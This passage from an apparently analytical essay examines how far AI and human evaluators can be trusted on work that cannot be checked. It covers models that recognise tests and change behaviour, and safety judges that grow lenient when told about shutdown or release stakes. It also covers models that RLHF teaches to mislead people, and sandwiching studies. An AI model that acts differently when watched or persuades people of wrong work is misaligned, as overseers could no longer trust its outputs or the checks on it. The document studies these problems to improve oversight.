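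Those results concern the ability to recognise a test when asked. Li and colleagues leave open whether models consider unprompted that they might be being tested, and act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises mixed evidence on that point. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, so a model can do both. In 2026, Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. Nayan and colleagues found that the abilities to recognise a test and to act on that recognition vary independently. Still, one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

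The reason a model suspects it is being tested also matters. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion that comes from the task from suspicion that comes from the environment, such as an unconvincing copy of a company's computer systems. If the suspicion comes from the task and real work includes the same tasks, the model will be equally suspicious during real work, so the test is still a fair guide to how it will behave there.

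A labelled answer can look exactly like the answers an AI judge sees every day, which is fairly good for testing judges. But the similarity also makes it hard to study whether judges recognise tests. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one task was to assess the safety of another AI's answer, and the model's ordinary reasoning about that answer could look like awareness of being tested.

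The models that Li and colleagues call "judges" were sorting transcripts, and nobody measured whether they judged other work more carefully when they recognised a test. The most direct evidence about judges comes from a slightly different experiment in *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), in which three openly available models labelled 1,520 AI responses as safe or unsafe. The judges labelled each response four times, once with neutral instructions and once after each of three statements about consequences: low scores would lead to retraining, low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, and high scores would lead to wide release.

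One judge called 33.1% of subtly harmful responses unsafe under neutral instructions, but only 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release. This is the largest shift the paper highlights. A keyword search of the judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of 4,560 cases, so someone reading it would not have noticed the cause.

The typical effect was much smaller and less consistent. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points towards leniency across two sets of safety prompts, but their detailed results average about 2.7 points on one set and 0.5 on the other. Of 72 comparisons, 46 moved towards leniency, 16 moved towards strictness, and 10 did not move. The experiment varied what the judges knew about the stakes, not whether they thought they were being tested. Still, it shows that a judge tested under neutral instructions may miss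 more harmful responses once its instructions mention what its verdicts will decide.

Testers can remove this difference by using the same instructions in the test and at work. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) recommends reporting what information a judge receives and comparing its verdicts with and without that information. To study the effect of recognizing a test, a tester could give a judge the same labelled cases twice, once as an obvious benchmark and once scattered through its normal queue.

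The premise also fails if the judge being used is a different version from the one tested. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) finds that a new version can change a judge's leniency, the direction of its criteria and its ability to tell items apart, and that newer versions do not reliably shift in one direction. It recommends running each new version on a fixed set of cases from the same field before using it. If only the leniency has changed, recalibration is enough, but if the ranking has changed, the old items need new scores. Two versions could still agree on all the fixed cases and disagree on the uncheckable ones.

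### Work shaped to pass the evaluator

Developers often train models on evaluators' approval, which changes the faults that the evaluators later have to find. Suppose a model writes 1,000 pieces of work, of which 200 have obvious faults and 100 have subtle ones. An evaluator catches 90% of the obvious faults and 10% of the subtle ones, and approves all the sound work. The developer trains the model to produce only the kinds of work that the evaluator approved, in the same proportions, and then repeats the process:

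| | Obvious faults per 1,000 | Subtle faults per 1,000 | Work that is faulty | Work approved | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 100 | 30% | 81% | 63% |
| After one round | 25 | 111 | 14% | 97% | 25% |
| After two rounds | 3 | 103 | 11% | 99% | 12% |

Training improves the work, cutting the faulty share by almost two-thirds. But the evaluator now catches only 12% of the faults that remain, although its skill has not changed and it would still catch 63% in a test set from before training. Its 99% approval rate also makes the work look much better than it is. The evaluator itself causes this form of spectrum bias, so a different evaluator would leave different faults.

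Training in this example only filters out faults, but it could also teach a model to make wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this with question answering and programming (RLHF is training on human feedback). When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test, correctness rose but human approval rose only slightly or fell. When they used an imperfect reward, approval rose much more, and people accepted wrong work more often. The models are old, but the comparison suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, taught them to persuade.

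Bowkis and colleagues expect this effect in AI-written alignment research, where the remaining errors will be those reviewers are least likely to catch. They add that AI systems may make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an AI agent might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Their arguments are about future research, and they accept that many errors in current models' work are relatively easy to catch.

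One remedy is to keep a second evaluator out of training and use it only for checking. This works best if the two evaluators miss different faults, but AI judges often make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges agreed with one another more than with the correct labels on all seven datasets that used graded scores. Where the task allows it, it is safer to reward results that a machine can verify, such as formal proofs. The premise is also easier to accept for work whose authors never had access to the evaluator's verdicts.

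### Stand-ins for uncheckable cases

Testers can't use truly uncheckable cases, but they can use cases that were uncheckable for the evaluator, or at the time:

| Stand-in | Premise it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that experts can check and novices can't | Resemblance, because the evaluator lacks needed knowledge | Tasks that experts can't check either |
| Research finished after a model's training cutoff | Resemblance, because the model must judge real research without having seen the result | Questions that research has not settled |
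| Questions that resolve later | Same behaviour, because the test cases are real cases | Questions that never resolve, or resolve too late |

This use of experts and novices, which Cotra proposed in 2021, is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between theirs. Novices try to get reliable work from the model without expert help, and experts then assess how well they did. The novices are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a model more capable than any person.

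*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first simple version of this experiment, which used existing answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions per condition, either from specialised exams or about a long story they had only five minutes to read. They could question an AI model as much as they liked.

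| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either the model or people alone, but each task had only four participants. Bowman and colleagues had excluded a fifth participant from each group for scoring too high without help to count as a novice. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which isn't possible when overseeing uncheckable work. Even so, when the group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on only 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the reading questions.

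Later results were less encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed Bowman's data and found that participants did worse on exam questions when they had more than one exchange with the model. Many participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy works while people know things the model does not, so it will work less well as models learn more.

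Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that novices were unlikely to know, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The model was right on 75% of them. After talking to it, 192 participants were right on 71%, significantly worse than if they had always accepted its answer. Showing participants arguments for both options made no difference overall, but it helped when the model was wrong.

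In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. Accuracy was 74% for those who saw only the model's answer, 73% for those who also got research suggestions from the model, and 73% for ten people with no AI help. The research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, apparently because they took support for any part of its reasoning as support for its conclusion. An evaluator who checks work after seeing a capable model's answer may therefore become more confident without becoming more accurate.

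These studies test whether people can judge answers they don't know, but they skip the training step in Cotra's design. The full version, in which novices train the model and experts look for what the novices missed, would also measure how far training on approval shapes the model's work. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to a less tidy task, in which people without software expertise get a model to write the requirements for a program. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

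Research finished after a model's training cutoff is closer to the work that alignment researchers need to judge. An AI evaluator could read the plans and early data from a completed project and predict what the researchers found. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using older models too, because more research has appeared since their cutoffs, but they have no results yet. The cases are biased because they include only questions that somebody managed to answer. The published answers may also be wrong. An evaluator could do well on all of these cases and still misjudge questions on which research stalls.

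When a question resolves later, the evaluator gives its verdict before anyone knows the answer, and the tester scores it afterwards. The evaluator can't treat test cases differently, because any real case may become one. These scores also narrow the range of possible overall accuracy. If half of the uncheckable cases in the earlier example eventually resolve, and the evaluator was right on 80% of those, its overall accuracy is between 60% and 90%, rather than 36% and 96%. Its accuracy on the remaining cases may be lower if easy questions tend to resolve first.

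In the meantime, someone has to decide how far to trust the verdicts. *ValueBlindBench* (2026) studies AI judges that assess the reasoning behind investments before anyone knows the returns. It warns that an untested judge may prefer long, confident reasoning that resembles professional memos, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Investors know that returns are noisy, but they may not know about the judge's bias. By the time the returns arrive, the developer may also have replaced the judge, so the track record will be for an older version.

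### Could a credential fill the gap?

A credential might show that an evaluator has something a test misses, such as an understanding of why the usual methods work and when they stop working. To find out, researchers would need to compare evaluators with and without the credential who score equally on known-answer tests, using their verdicts on cases that nobody could check at the time but that resolved later. The Pennsylvania study of doctors came close, but its estimate of the effect of board certification was too imprecise to settle the question, and its doctors were treating patients whose outcomes were soon known.

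Recchia and colleagues provide a little evidence from work that is harder to check. In their second study, they asked participants about their medical, legal and constructed-language experience, and none of these significantly predicted accuracy. However, self-reported experience is a much weaker credential than a licence, and the participants were freelancers recruited as non-experts. A surgeon would probably have done much better on the surgery questions.

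Where no answer key exists, people's credentials can affect their verdicts without showing whose verdicts are better. *Judge AI* (2026) compares how professional judges, law students and AI models decide cases. Legally irrelevant sympathy for a party influenced the professional judges but not the students or the models. By the paper's standard, the judges, who had the strongest credentials, followed the law less closely than the other groups. Someone who thinks judges should temper the law with sympathy would see the same result as a benefit of experience.

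*Legal Research Bench* (2026), like the First Proof test set, used people chosen for their credentials to supply the answer key. Three attorneys judged whether AI responses met 341 specific requirements, and the majority verdict became the correct answer. Their law licences did not make them agree on how to apply the requirements, as they matched the majority verdict 83.4% of the time (a kappa of 0.644). If each attorney's own vote counted towards the majority, they must have split two to one on about half the requirements. Three AI judges matched the majority slightly better, with kappas of 0.708 to 0.726.

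Bowkis and colleagues list careful selection and training of judges as ways to improve human supervision, but think these will probably not be enough because human judgement itself is limited. The threat of losing a credential gives its holder a reason to be careful even on cases that nobody is testing, but the threat is credible only if someone might eventually discover the mistake. It can therefore support the same-behaviour premise for work whose correct answer will become known later, but it is weakest for work whose errors may never be discovered.
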